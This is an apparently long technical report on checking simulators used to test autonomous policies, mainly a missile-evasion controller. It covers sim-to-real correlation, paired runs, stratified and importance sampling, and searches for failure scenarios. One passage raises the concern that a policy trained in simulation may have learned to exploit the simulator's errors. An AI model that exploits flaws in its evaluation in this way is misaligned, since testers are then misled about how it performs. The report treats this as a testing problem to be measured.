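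Three policies are too few to conclude much about correlation. Fisher's standard error divides by √(n − 3), which is zero here, so it can't give a confidence interval. A simulator that ranked three policies at random would get the order right one time in six, and three unrelated points produce a correlation of 0.98 or more about 6 percent of the time. The evidence for the offset is also weak, since each live score comes from 15 runs and a difference of 7 to 14 points is only one or two runs. Still, five of the six comparisons erred in the same direction, which a tester would want to know before relying on the simulated scores.

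| Study | Unit compared | What matched between simulation and reality | r for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues | 9 policies | Room, start, goal and robot dimensions for each run | 0.18, or 0.844 after tuning |
| Kim and colleagues | Policies | Type of task | 0.96 |
| X Square Robot | 5 or 8 tasks, one policy | Scene, objects and arm control | 0.96 or 0.74 |
| Sato and colleagues | 3 policies | Workspace, object positions and success criteria | 0.98 and 0.99 |

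The table doesn't show whether the policies were trained on real or simulated data, which matters for simulation-trained software. X Square Robot and Sato and colleagues used policies that had learned their tasks from real demonstrations, and the main policies in MolmoSpaces had trained mostly on real data, so these policies had little or no opportunity to exploit faults in the simulator that later tested them. The missile-evasion software learned in simulation, as the Habitat policies did, and its training may have taught it to exploit the simulator's errors. The Habitat study, the oldest of the group, is therefore the nearest precedent, and it found a correlation of 0.18 before tuning. The high correlations reported in 2026 may not apply to the missile-evasion software.

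### How the choice of policies changes the correlation

The correlation depends on which policies the researchers include as well as on the simulator. Imagine a perfect simulator that gives every policy's true success rate. Each policy gets 20 live runs. If the true rates average 70 percent, chance moves a measured live rate by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The expected correlation is then roughly

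r ≈ σ_true / √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

where σ_true is the standard deviation of the true rates across policies and σ_noise is that of the chance variation. If σ_true is 15 points, r comes out near 0.83. If the policies are more alike and σ_true is 5 points, r drops to about 0.44, although the simulator is still perfect. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* gives a similar warning that Pearson's r can be unstable when live success rates lie close together.

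A wide range has the opposite effect. Suppose four policies have simulated and live scores of (70, 70), (70, 80), (80, 70) and (80, 80). Their correlation is zero. Adding a fifth policy that nearly always fails, with a score of 10 in both settings, raises the correlation to 0.97, but the simulated scores still don't help anyone choose among the four good policies.

Researchers often widen the range of policy quality on purpose. Kadian and colleagues chose their training settings to produce policies of varied quality, and Sato and colleagues trained one of their three policies from scratch for the same reason. This is a sensible way to examine a simulator, but the simulator will probably help less than the published correlation suggests when a programme is choosing between two good versions of its software. In the Habitat study, five of the nine policies had live path-length scores between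 0.58 and 0.66. Among those five, the correlation between live and tuned-simulator scores, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.55, compared with 0.875 for all nine.

### An error that the correlation hides

The same published scores contain a large error that affects only some of the policies. Of the nine policies, three used a depth camera, three used a colour image, and three used depth that a separate network estimated from a colour image.

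| What the policy used | Average live path-length score | Average in the tuned simulator | Largest difference for one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Colour image | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Colour image with estimated depth | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

For the first six policies, the simulated score was within 0.04 of the live score. For the three with estimated depth, it was too low by 0.08, 0.14 and 0.16. The depth estimator may have worked less well on rendered images than on real ones, but the scores alone are not enough to establish the cause. The correlation of 0.875 would have falsely reassured a team whose only policy used estimated depth, since those policies had the largest errors in the study.

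Averaging over conditions can hide errors too, as with the turn and the dive in the previous section. *A Practical Recipe* shows how a simulator can order policies well and still be wrong about what makes them fail. It measures the harm done by four kinds of change: lighting and image quality, the arrangement of objects, the wording of the instruction, and unfamiliar objects. For policy m and change d, with S as the success rate, the measure is

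I(m, d) = (highest S over the changes − S under d) / (highest S − lowest S)

so the least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most harm to the five policies (an average of 1.0), followed by rearranged objects (0.68). In VLA-Arena, rearranged objects did the most harm (1.0) and unfamiliar ones did much less (0.30). Yet VLA-Arena ranked the policies quite well under rearrangement, with a ρ of 0.8. A developer who trusted it could have chosen a good policy and then spent months fixing the wrong weakness.

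Among the three simulators, however, those that ranked policies better also matched the real robot more closely on which changes did harm. If that pattern held generally, a high correlation across policies would be indirect evidence that policies fail in the simulator where they would fail on the real robot. Three simulators are not enough to establish the pattern, and VLA-Arena's average correlation was only slightly lower than REALM's, even though REALM put all four changes in the correct order.

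The paper also reports that lightly training the policies further on simulated examples raised REALM's average r from 0.785 to 0.878. With too many examples, REALM reflected the policies' weaknesses less accurately than with no further training. Testers of a frozen policy can't use this remedy, because further training would change the policy they have to test.

### Paired runs of one policy

A tester with only one policy should correlate simulated and live performance across paired runs. Each pair consists of a live run and a simulated run of that policy from matching starting conditions. A pair supplies one data point, so twenty live runs, each from a different starting condition, give twenty points. If the runs are independent, a correlation of 0.8 over twenty pairs has a 95% Fisher confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.92.

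The crew will never hit the planned height, speed and heading exactly, so testers should fly first and then start the simulator from the conditions the instruments recorded at handover, including wind and fuel weight. Averaging many simulated runs from each start is better than using a single run, which would add its own random variation.

Where possible, the score should be a measured quantity rather than success or failure. If the aircraft survives 19 of 20 live runs, a correlation based on survival depends almost entirely on one failure. The closest distance between aircraft and missile differs from run to run, so every run adds some information. A measured quantity can also reveal differences that success rates hide. X Square Robot's policy for putting a spoon into a bowl succeeded in every live run and in 80 percent of simulated ones, but these fairly similar rates hid a difference in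 how easily it picked up the spoon. The real robot did so at the first try, while the simulated one needed about ten attempts in the run that the company describes and had similar trouble in nearly every other run.

Here is an invented set of six paired runs, with the closest missile distance in metres. The simulated values are averages over many runs.

| Height at handover | Missile from | Simulated | Live | Live minus simulated |
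|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Ahead | 120 | 118 | −2 |
| High | Side | 90 | 93 | +3 |
| High | Behind | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Low | Ahead | 110 | 85 | −25 |
| Low | Side | 80 | 57 | −23 |
| Low | Behind | 50 | 24 | −26 |

The correlation over these runs is 0.92, because both simulator and aircraft do best against a missile from ahead and worst against one from behind. But the last column shows that at low height the simulator overstates the distance by about 25 metres every time. Because the correlation doesn't reflect this error, testers should report the differences alongside r and sort them by starting condition. A correlation over all nine policies of a Habitat-style study would not have shown that the error occurs at low height, because it uses only the average of each policy's runs.

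Run-level correlations rise when the test mixes very easy and very hard starts, just as correlations across policies rise when the range of quality is wide, so testers should state the set of scenarios. Random variation between live runs also limits how high these correlations can be. The six runs above contain almost no random variation, but if repeated live runs from the same start varied with a standard deviation of 15 metres, even a perfect simulator would reach a correlation of only about 0.86, given the spread of 25 metres between the simulated averages. Testers can estimate this limit before flying by picking one simulated run at random from each start and correlating it with the average of the other simulated runs from that start.

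Kadian and colleagues and Sato and colleagues both matched the starting conditions of their live and simulated runs, so they could have compared individual runs within each policy, but the correlations they published are across policies. X Square Robot's result comes closer because it concerns one policy, but each of its points averages all the runs in a task. The run-level correlation also determines how far simulated runs can reduce the number of live ones. Testers have to compare the simulator with the aircraft state by state to find when in a run the simulator goes wrong.

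Pairing simulated runs with flights against a virtual missile doesn't reveal errors in the missile model if both use the same one. The paired results could agree almost perfectly while both give the wrong distance for a real missile.

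## How are visited states turned into live test points?

Testers control only the start of a live run, so they have to work back from the states a policy visits to the starting conditions that lead there. They can do this with simulated runs because each log records the start and everything that followed. In a hypothetical example, a team has 20 live runs for one version of the missile-evasion software.

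### Freezing the policy and simulating its runs

The team first freezes one version of the policy. According to *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025), developers usually choose it by taking versions that score well in simulation and trying them on the real system until one performs well. *RACE* (2026) offers a way to shorten the list of candidates by comparing each saved version's predictions with a fixed set of successful recorded runs. This comparison requires no new runs, so it doesn't show which states the chosen version will reach.

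The team needs simulated runs of exactly the version it will fly, because training the same design again may produce different behaviour. In *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), which trained a simulated wingman to hold formation, only about half of the training runs produced an agent similar to the one presented. That agent chose a new action every second during training and every tenth of a second during testing. Changing a setting like this can alter which states a policy reaches, so the team should freeze such settings too.

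Next, the team writes down the mix of scenarios and opponents: how often the missile comes from each direction, how far away it is when the aircraft detects it, which guidance law it follows, and how the aircraft is flying at that moment. The mix should reflect the missions the aircraft will fly, which may differ from the scenarios used in training. If people disagree about the mix, the team can log each scenario separately and reweight the scenarios later without rerunning the simulations.

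The team next runs the policy in simulation. The LEAD developers ran their final policy for 9,000 episodes of 600 seconds from random starting positions, or 54 million actions at ten per second. The number of runs a team needs depends on the rarest region it wants to find. In 10,000 runs, a region that the policy enters once in 100 runs will appear about 100 times, give or take 10. A region that it enters once in 10,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of not appearing.

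### From states to groups of runs

A logged state may contain dozens of numbers. The team reduces it to a few variables that the crew can set or the instruments can measure, such as height, speed, bank angle and missile distance, and divides each variable's range into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a region, so four variables with three intervals each give 81 regions and six give 729, far more than 20 live runs can check. But if the team leaves out the rate of descent, a gentle descent through 1,000 metres and a steep dive through it count as the same state, though the simulator may be accurate for only one of them.

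A run crosses many regions, so the team also needs a rule for grouping runs. It could label each run by the most demanding region it enters, or let an algorithm group similar runs. *Learning from the Test* (2026) uses an algorithm to group runs in which a trained agent failed. It measures the distance between two runs with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses them in time to line them up, then repeatedly merges the closest groups until it reaches a threshold the tester sets.

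Raising the threshold reduced the number of groups, but a simulated two-legged walker still had hundreds of behaviour patterns at the highest threshold, 30 percent of the largest merging distance. The number of patterns therefore depends partly on the threshold the tester chooses. A team with 20 live runs can use only a handful of groups, so each group will contain runs that differ in ways that might matter.

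### Why testers draw whole runs

Drawing whole runs at random gives each run the same chance of being chosen, and each live run then produces its own sequence of states. The team could instead draw 20 individual states at random from all the logged runs, but the crew couldn't start a live run in most of those states. That draw would also favour long runs. If half the runs end after 10 seconds and half after 30, three quarters of the logged states come from the long ones.

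Neighbouring states also contain much of the same information. For a quantity such as height, let φ be the correlation between one time step and the next, and assume that the correlation shrinks by the factor φ with each further step. If a single state has variance σ², the average over N steps has a variance of about

(σ²/N) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

For N independent states it would be σ²/N. The correlated states therefore tell us as much about the average as this number of independent ones:

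N(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

Four 30-second runs, recorded ten times a second, give 1,200 states. With φ = 0.95, they carry about as much information as 31 independent states (1,200 × 0.05/1.95).

Even 31 may be too high, because the formula assumes that the correlation fades within a run. A run that begins low may stay low until it ends. If lasting differences between runs account for half of the variance, the same 1,200 states count as only about seven independent ones. Recording the state a hundred times a second wouldn't help, but flying more runs from different starts would.

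### Random and stratified draws

In simple random sampling, the team draws 20 of the simulated runs with equal probability and flies the live aircraft from their starting conditions. The simulator doesn't affect which starts are chosen, because the starts of randomly drawn runs are random draws from the scenario mix. Apart from chance variation, the test flights will therefore visit states about as often as live flights across the whole mix would, even if the simulator predicted different frequencies.

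Random draws can miss rare outcomes, however. If 5 percent of simulated runs end in a low dive, 20 random draws have a 36 percent chance of including none. Stratified sampling avoids this by setting the number of draws from each group in advance. *Learning Probabilistic Trajectory Models of Aircraft in Terminal Airspace from Position Data* (2018) also chooses the group first when generating artificial flight paths, picking a cluster according to its share and then a whole trajectory within it.

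The table divides the team's simulated runs into four groups. The last column gives the average difference between the live and simulated closest missile distance, which the team doesn't know yet.

| What the simulated run does | Share of runs | Live runs in proportion | Live runs after adjustment | Live minus simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns away at height | 50% | 10 | 9 | 0 m |
| Weaves at height | 30% | 6 | 5 | −5 m |
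| Dives and levels off high | 15% | 3 | 3 | −15 m |
| Dives and levels off low | 5% | 1 | 3 | −30 m |

Across all runs, the average difference is −5.25 metres. If the differences within each group have a standard deviation of 10 metres, a simple random sample of 20 runs estimates this average with a standard error of 2.8 metres. The proportional stratified sample reduces the standard error to 2.2 metres because it fixes the number of runs from each group. Simple random sampling would need about 32 runs to do as well. The gain depends on how much the average simulator error differs between groups, and would be almost zero if the groups had similar errors.

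One live run in the lowest dives can't show how much the results vary there. The adjusted sample takes two runs from the common groups and gives them to the rare one, which raises the standard error only to 2.3 metres. The team must then weight each group's average by its share of runs:

estimate = Σ (share of group) × (average result in group)

Without the weights, the expected result would be −8 metres instead of −5.25. By giving each group a consequence weight, teams can in this way move more runs to groups where a failure would be more serious.

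If the simulator is wrong about where the policy goes, the weighted estimate of the live average is still unbiased, because the starts come from the scenario mix in known proportions. A poor simulator does make the groups less useful.

Drawing runs at random from each group is better for testing than choosing one typical run, which would leave the group's unusual members untested. Typical runs are convenient for summarising traffic. *Trajectory Clustering, Modelling, and Selection with the Focus on Airspace Protection* (2016), for example, replaces recorded flights with a small set of weighted representative trajectories.

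### Recovering the starts and ordering the flights

The first entry in each drawn log is the starting condition, but the crew may not be able to reproduce it. A steady start is easier to repeat. In *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), every simulated manoeuvre starts at 15,000 feet, with 1.5 seconds of steady, wings-level flight before and after. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) tested policies for Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station. In one of the simulators, Astrobee always began docked, which fixed its position and orientation.

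After moving a drawn start to the nearest one the crew can fly, the team needs to check that the policy still reaches the same state. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) compared trials from five real starting conditions per object with simulated trials from 100 slightly altered versions of them. A flight team could similarly run 100 simulations with small errors in height, speed and heading. If 90 of them enter the low dive, the test point is good. If only 30 do, the crew would need about seven attempts for a 90 percent chance of seeing the dive at least once, so the team should look for another start.

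Some starting states will be too dangerous to fly. Replacing them with safer ones changes the mix of states tested, so the team should record what share of the simulated runs it excluded. If that share is 8 percent, the average result from the live tests applies only to the other 92 percent.

Testers then order the points from safe to demanding. They can base this order on the simulated logs, using values such as each run's highest load factor and lowest height. The flight-manoeuvre study uses a test card, a fixed list of seven manoeuvres whose structural loads rise through the sortie. The Astrobee team tested its policies in the training simulator, then in a second simulator that ran the same control code as the robot. The team then tested one policy on ground hardware that could move in two dimensions, and later on the space station. A second simulator is useful for any simulation-trained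 policy, because the policy can't have learned to exploit faults that only the second simulator has.

Flying the points from easiest to hardest conflicts with the advice to randomise, because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel and so weighs least at the hardest points. Testers can sort the points into three or four blocks of rising difficulty, randomise the order within each block, and repeat an early point at the end. Before moving to the next block, they should check that the live loads and heights stayed close to the predictions.

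### Letting each result choose the next test

The team could also wait for each live result before choosing the next test. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* for laboratories with several robot policies and many tasks. They fit a statistical model to the results so far, use it to choose the next policy and task to test, and update it after the new trials.

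The model predicts a distribution of outcomes for each pair of policy and task. It is a mixture density network, a neural network that outputs several weighted bell curves. It can therefore represent a policy that usually does well but sometimes fails badly, whereas an average would hide the failures. It also uses the wording of the tasks, since a result on one task may help predict the result on another with a similar description. For an aircraft, a result from one starting condition could similarly help predict results from nearby ones.

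The selection rule looks for the trial with the largest expected information gain. Many slightly different versions of the model each predict the outcome of a possible trial, and the gain is

gain = (uncertainty of the combined prediction) − (average uncertainty of the separate predictions)

For example, every version of the model might predict a 50 percent chance of survival from one starting condition. The outcome is uncertain, but the versions agree, so the gain is zero and another trial there would do little to improve the model. At another start, half the versions predict 10 percent and half predict 90 percent. The combined prediction is again 50 percent, with an uncertainty of 1 bit, but each version's prediction has an uncertainty of only 0.47 bits. The gain is the difference, 0.53 bits, because a live result would help show which versions are wrong.

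Trials also differ in how much time and effort they take. Anwar and colleagues point out that someone must reset the scene for every trial, and that changing tasks can mean rearranging objects or even changing robots. Their rule therefore considers the time and effort a trial takes as well as the information it provides. For example, suppose a crew ranks starts by information gained per minute. A start that offers 0.53 bits but needs 12 minutes of climbing and repositioning yields 0.044 bits per minute. A nearby start that offers 0.25 bits and takes 4 minutes yields 0.063, so the crew would fly the nearby one first.

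Anwar and colleagues tested the method on existing results from real robots and simulations. They report a "50% reduction in estimates of the mean performance" for a fixed cost budget, presumably meaning that the error in those estimates fell by half.

Liao, Cui and colleagues later studied a situation closer to that of a tester with one frozen policy. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), they evaluated one robot-arm policy on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position, the table's height and a camera's position. As a reference, they ran all 2,331 combinations that the arm could reach, at about a minute each. They then replayed the recorded results as if they had only 100 trials per task, choosing the first 30 at random and the rest by various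 selection rules.

Adaptive selection typically needed 60 to 80 trials to predict the scores as accurately as 100 random trials did. It saved 50 to 65 trials on a measure that also rewards the model for accurate estimates of its own uncertainty, and its accuracy varied less between replays. The comparison included Anwar and colleagues' pairing of model and rule, but the same rule worked best with a set of separately trained networks. Liao and colleagues found random selection "a strong baseline", which most of the adaptive methods matched or beat, whereas Anwar and colleagues had dismissed it as costly and unreliable.

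These savings may not carry over to flight testing. The method starts with 30 random trials, which exceeds the team's whole budget of 20. The team could train the model on simulated runs first, but the model's early choices would then depend on the simulator the team is trying to check. Liao and colleagues also treated each result as repeatable because their policy behaved consistently when they repeated a trial, but wind and sensor noise make flights vary. A rule that picks the most informative trial may choose the most dangerous start first, so it should choose only within the current block of difficulty.

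One of the rules that Liao and colleagues tried could suit visited states well. It chooses the test x that makes this sum smallest:

Σ p(x′) × (expected uncertainty at x′ after a test at x)

Liao and colleagues gave every condition x′ the same weight p(x′). A flight team could instead set the weight to the share of runs that start near x′, and have the model predict the difference between live and simulated results rather than the live score. The rule would then select tests that reduce uncertainty about the simulator's error where the policy often flies.

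Adaptive selection favours conditions where the outcome is hard to predict, so the plain average of the live scores no longer estimates the policy's average score. With 20 live runs, the team would do better to fly about 15 stratified points and choose the last five based on those results.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers have long chosen tests by expected use, a method called testing by operational profile that John Musa wrote about in 1993. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines an operation as a major task that returns control to the system when it finishes, and an operational profile as the complete set of operations with their probabilities. Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone service in which 18 percent of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17 percent are unanswered ones, and 15 percent are fax calls. These operations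 would then get 18, 17 and 15 of every 100 test cases.

An operation corresponds to a whole run, since it has a beginning and an end. The method also allows for rare but important operations. Williams's (2014) tutorial divides test cases and test time by criticality as well as by the profile. Software is easier to test in one respect, because an engineer can start a fax call at will, while a flight crew can only set up the starting conditions and wait for the dive.

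According to slides from a software course at RIT, the results of such tests are "highly valid" but depend on the accuracy of the profile. A telephone company can measure its profile by counting calls, but testers can count only simulated states before the first flight.

### When the aircraft goes somewhere else

The main objection to choosing test points this way is that the simulator may be wrong about where the policy goes. A team might plan three live runs to cover a low dive, but the aircraft could level off high each time. The live average would still be sound, but the low-dive states that worried the team would remain untested.

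The team can find this out by comparing live visits with predicted ones after each sortie. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems already recommends iterative testing, so the check fits into existing practice. As with paired runs, the simulated runs start from the conditions recorded at handover. A suitable two-sample test is a permutation test on whole runs:

1. For each live run, simulate 99 runs from its recorded start, with realistic variation in wind and sensor noise.
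2. Calculate the share of time that each run spends in each region. Average these shares over the live runs, and separately over the simulated ones.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the two averages over all regions and halve the total. The result, D, is the share of time that would have to move between regions to make the averages equal.
4. For each start, pick one of the 100 runs at random, treat it as the live one, and recalculate D. Repeat this 999 times.
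5. The p-value is (1 + the number of recalculated values at least as large as the real D)/1,000.

If the simulator reproduces live behaviour, the live run is one of 100 similar runs, and D will be unusually large only by chance. The test keeps each run whole because neighbouring states are correlated. Treating the 1,200 states from four runs as independent would overstate the amount of information in them by a factor of about 39.

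Here are invented results from a sortie with four live runs.

| Region | Predicted share of time | Live share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle flight | 40% | 36% |
| Hard turn at height | 35% | 33% |
| Steep dive | 20% | 16% |
| Low and slow | 5% | 15% |

D is 10 percentage points, mostly because the aircraft spent three times as long as predicted flying low and slow. The strength of this evidence depends on how that time was spread across the runs. If each run spent about 15 percent of its time there, the simulator is probably wrong, but if one run spent 60 percent there and the others none, a single gust could be the reason.

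The team should add points near the place where the live and simulated runs first diverge, which may be well before the region with the largest difference. An aircraft that turns too slowly at second 5 may be too low at second 12, and more tests of low flight would show only the result of the slow turn. The team can search the simulated logs for other starting conditions that lead to the same turn. If the aircraft reaches a region that the simulator never predicted, the logs contain no such starting conditions, and the crew has to repeat the live start with small changes. Some of the new runs can later help correct the simulator.

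With few runs, the comparison often misses even large differences. In another invented case, the policy enters a region in 20 percent of simulated runs and 40 percent of live ones. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level on the number of live runs that enter the region has an 18 percent chance of detecting the difference after four runs and a 58 percent chance after twenty. A high p-value after one sortie is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is right, and the team should pool results from all sorties with the same version of the policy.

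Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. Six separate sorties, each tested at the 5 percent level, have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one alarm even if the simulator is perfect. This is tolerable if an alarm leads only to one or two extra runs, but a team that would reject the simulator because of an alarm needs a stricter threshold.

The test can't detect differences in variables that the team left out when it reduced the state. It is also very likely to miss differences in rare behaviour when there are few live runs. One live visit to a region that never appeared in 10,000 simulated runs is strong evidence of a difference, but a small set of live runs may not include such a visit. If 20 live runs never enter a region, the aircraft could still enter it in up to 14 percent of runs, at 95 percent confidence. If the aircraft enters a region in 1 percent of runs, the team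 would need about 300 live runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it there at least once.

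## How should rare but dangerous states get live runs?

Random draws can miss rare states, so testers can start extra live runs from conditions that led to a dangerous region in simulation. They then have to decide how many runs to take away from ordinary flying, and they have to correct the results for oversampling the dangerous conditions.

### Frequency, spread and consequence

Suppose 1 percent of a policy's runs include a low, fast dive, and 30 percent of those runs fail. Of the other runs, 0.5 percent fail. Overall, about 0.8 percent of runs fail, and about 38 percent of the failures are in runs that include the dive.

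Some failures cost more than others. A *consequence weight* is a number stating how costly a failure in a given region would be. If a pilot can usually eject after a failure at height but not after one near the ground, testers might give the dive a weight of 20 and everything else a weight of 1. The expected loss per run is then

L = Σ p_h c_h f_h

where p_h is the share of runs in region h, c_h is its consequence weight and f_h is its failure rate. Here L is 0.01 × 20 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 1 × 0.005, or 0.065, and the dive accounts for 92 percent of it.

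To estimate L, testers put the live failure rate for each region into the formula, as in stratified sampling. With n_h live runs in region h, the variance of the estimate is

Σ p_h² c_h² σ_h² / n_h

where σ_h is the standard deviation of the outcome from run to run. For a pass-or-fail result it equals √(f_h(1 − f_h)), which is 0.46 in the dive and 0.07 elsewhere.

One more run in region h reduces the variance by roughly p_h² c_h² σ_h² / n_h². If that saving is larger in one region than in another, testers gain by moving a run there, so the best division makes the savings equal. This gives the allocation rule:

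n_h is proportional to p_h σ_h c_h

The table applies it to 100 live runs, adding one factor at a time.

| Runs in proportion to | Runs in the dive | Other runs | Standard error of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 | 99 | 0.092 |
| Frequency × spread | 6 | 94 | 0.038 |
| Frequency × spread × consequence | 57 | 43 | 0.016 |

With a single run in the dive, the standard error is larger than the loss, because the measured failure rate there can only be 0 or 100 percent. The full rule removes more than half of the ordinary runs, but this has little effect because even 99 ordinary runs would have a 61 percent chance of containing no failure, compared with 81 percent for the 43 that remain. Under this rule, a team with only 20 live runs would put 11 in the dive.

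Before the first flight, σ_h must come from simulation. If the simulated dive never fails, σ_h is zero and the rule gives the dive no live runs, even though the simulator may be wrong. Testers can instead set σ_h to 0.5, the largest possible value for a pass-or-fail result, in regions where they doubt the simulator. In this example, that raises the dive's share only from 57 runs to 59. To estimate the simulator's error rather than the loss, testers can use the same rule with σ_h as the spread of the differences between live and simulated results.

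### Are the weights too subjective?

No experiment can determine the weight, which is the number of failures at height that are as bad as one near the ground. Officials who care most about the crew may choose a different weight from those who care most about the mission. A weight of 10 would put 40 runs in the dive and a weight of 40 would put 72 there, but if the right weight is 20, either plan raises the standard error by only about 6 percent.

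The estimated loss is much more sensitive to the weight, rising from 0.035 with a weight of 10 to 0.125 with a weight of 40, although the policy fails equally often. Testers should therefore report the failure rate in each region alongside the weighted total, so that readers can apply their own weights. They should also set the weights before flying, so that no one can adjust them afterward to make a disappointing result look acceptable.

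The allocation rule doesn't account for the danger of the tests. At a 30 percent failure rate, 57 runs in the dive would produce about 17 failures, and no programme can lose 17 aircraft. Testers can make a missile hit harmless by using a virtual missile. For the dive, they could set an artificial floor at 3,000 metres and count a descent through it as a crash, although the thinner air at that height would change how the aircraft responds. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems also describes runtime assurance, a monitor that takes over from the software under test when something goes wrong. A takeover cuts the run short, so the team has to decide in advance whether to count that run as a failure.

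### Importance sampling

Extra dive runs inflate the raw failure rate. In the 57–43 plan, about 17 percent of live runs would fail, compared with 0.8 percent in the scenario mix. *Importance sampling* corrects this by reweighting each run, so it also works when testers favour dangerous starts without sorting them into groups.

Let p(x) be the probability of starting condition x in the scenario mix, and q(x) the probability with which testers draw it. They multiply each result f(x) by p(x)/q(x) and take the average:

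estimate = (1/n) Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] f(x_i)

The estimate is unbiased because q cancels when we work out its expected value:

Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x)

This requires q to be above zero wherever the scenario mix could produce a failure. In the 57–43 plan, each dive run gets a weight of 0.01/0.57, or 0.018, and each ordinary run gets 0.99/0.43, or 2.3. These weights bring the expected failure rate back to 0.8 percent. To estimate the loss, testers also multiply each failure by its consequence weight.

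The method goes wrong when testers rarely draw something that is common in use. Suppose high-speed turns make up 10 percent of the scenario mix but only 0.1 percent of the test draws, because nobody thought them dangerous. Each turn drawn then has a weight of 100. A set of 100 runs has a 90 percent chance of including no such turn, in which case the estimate misses all failures on these turns. If the set does include one and it fails, that run alone adds 100/100 to the estimate, raising the estimated failure rate to at least 100 percent. The estimate would still be correct on average over many test campaigns, but this doesn't help testers who run only one.

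A simple precaution is to draw half of the starts from the ordinary scenario mix. Then q(x) is at least half of p(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed 2.

Large weights also arise when testers change an opponent's behaviour throughout a run, because a run's weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step. A ratio of 1.02 at each of 300 steps gives a weight of about 380, and a ratio of 0.98 gives about 0.002. Testers can avoid most of this by changing the opponent's behaviour only at the few moments that decide the outcome.

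Feng, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan concentrated on rare, dangerous moments in a study of road vehicles published in *Nature* in 2023. They drove a real car on an urban track and a highway track among virtual vehicles trained to create dangerous situations. The team removed the long stretches of traffic data in which everyone behaves as expected, and kept events such as a driver running a red light (Michigan Engineering, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, 2023). The university says this reduced the test miles required by 99.99 percent, which would be a factor of 10,000, although the factor in its headline is 1,000.

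Missile-evasion testers are unlikely to match that saving. Road engineers can estimate p from real traffic, and Michigan Engineering describes intersection sensors in Ann Arbor and Detroit that supply such data. Military planners probably have no comparable record of missile attacks, so their p rests on assumptions, and any error in p carries over into the weights. Driving among virtual cars also can't show whether real drivers behave like them, and the virtual missile has the same limitation.

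### Searching the simulator for failures

The allocation rule works only for regions that testers already know about. If the policy enters a region once in 100,000 runs, 10,000 random simulated runs will probably miss it. A search algorithm can find such a region sooner by using the results so far to choose the next simulated run. *Failure search* looks for scenarios in which the policy does badly, and *boundary search* looks for scenarios where a small change turns success into failure.

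The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, developed at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, searches for boundaries. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, describe how it works:

1. The tool simulates some scenarios and fits a Gaussian process to the scores. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried scenario and how uncertain that prediction is.
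2. It rates possible new scenarios by combining the slope of the predicted score with the uncertainty. A steep slope suggests a boundary, and high uncertainty indicates a part of the space that the search has barely explored.
3. It simulates highly rated scenarios, refits the model and repeats.
4. A clustering algorithm then groups the results by outcome and picks out neighbouring scenarios from different groups. These become candidates for live tests.

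In one example, a simulated undersea vehicle had to cross a two-kilometre area to a goal and reach a recovery point before its battery ran out. The search varied the positions of three obstacles, so six numbers described each scenario. On mathematical functions with known boundaries, the search covered nearly all of the boundary with fewer than half as many samples as a Latin hypercube needed, but going from two inputs to three greatly increased the number of samples. None of these tests show how well the chosen scenarios work on a live range. The laboratory installed the tool at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, and the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook still lists it as a resource, with the warning that boundary search needs sufficiently representative models.

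A small simulator error can change the outcome of a scenario near the boundary between success and failure. This makes such scenarios sensitive live tests, but it also means that a good simulator will often predict the wrong outcome. That is another reason to compare a measured margin, such as the closest missile distance, as well as success and failure.

### From simulated failures to a test track

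In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used the results of a search in simulation to run tests on a real track. Their self-driving car, a Lincoln running the open-source Apollo software, had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, stopped partway and continued. The scenario varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

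The team built a simulated copy of the track and drew 1,294 combinations at random, of which 2 percent were unsafe. They chose seven to run on the track itself: two unsafe, two clearly safe, and three marginal ones, which were safe but close to unsafe combinations. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. About eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day completing roughly 25 runs. The published results cover 23 of them.

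| Verdict in simulation | Unsafe live runs | Safe live runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe or marginal (5 cases) | 1 | 14 |

Of the track runs that repeated simulated failures, 62.5 percent were unsafe, including one collision, while 93.3 percent of the other runs were safe. If the simulated and live results had been unrelated, there would have been less than a 1 percent chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs were simulated failures. The search also saved a lot of track time, since 23 random combinations would have had only a 37 percent chance of including any simulated failures.

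The percentages are imprecise. The eight runs in the top row came from only two cases, and even if they were independent, the 95 percent interval for 62.5 percent would run from about 24 to 91 percent. Results also varied widely between repeats. In one marginal case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs, so a single live run of each case could have been very misleading.

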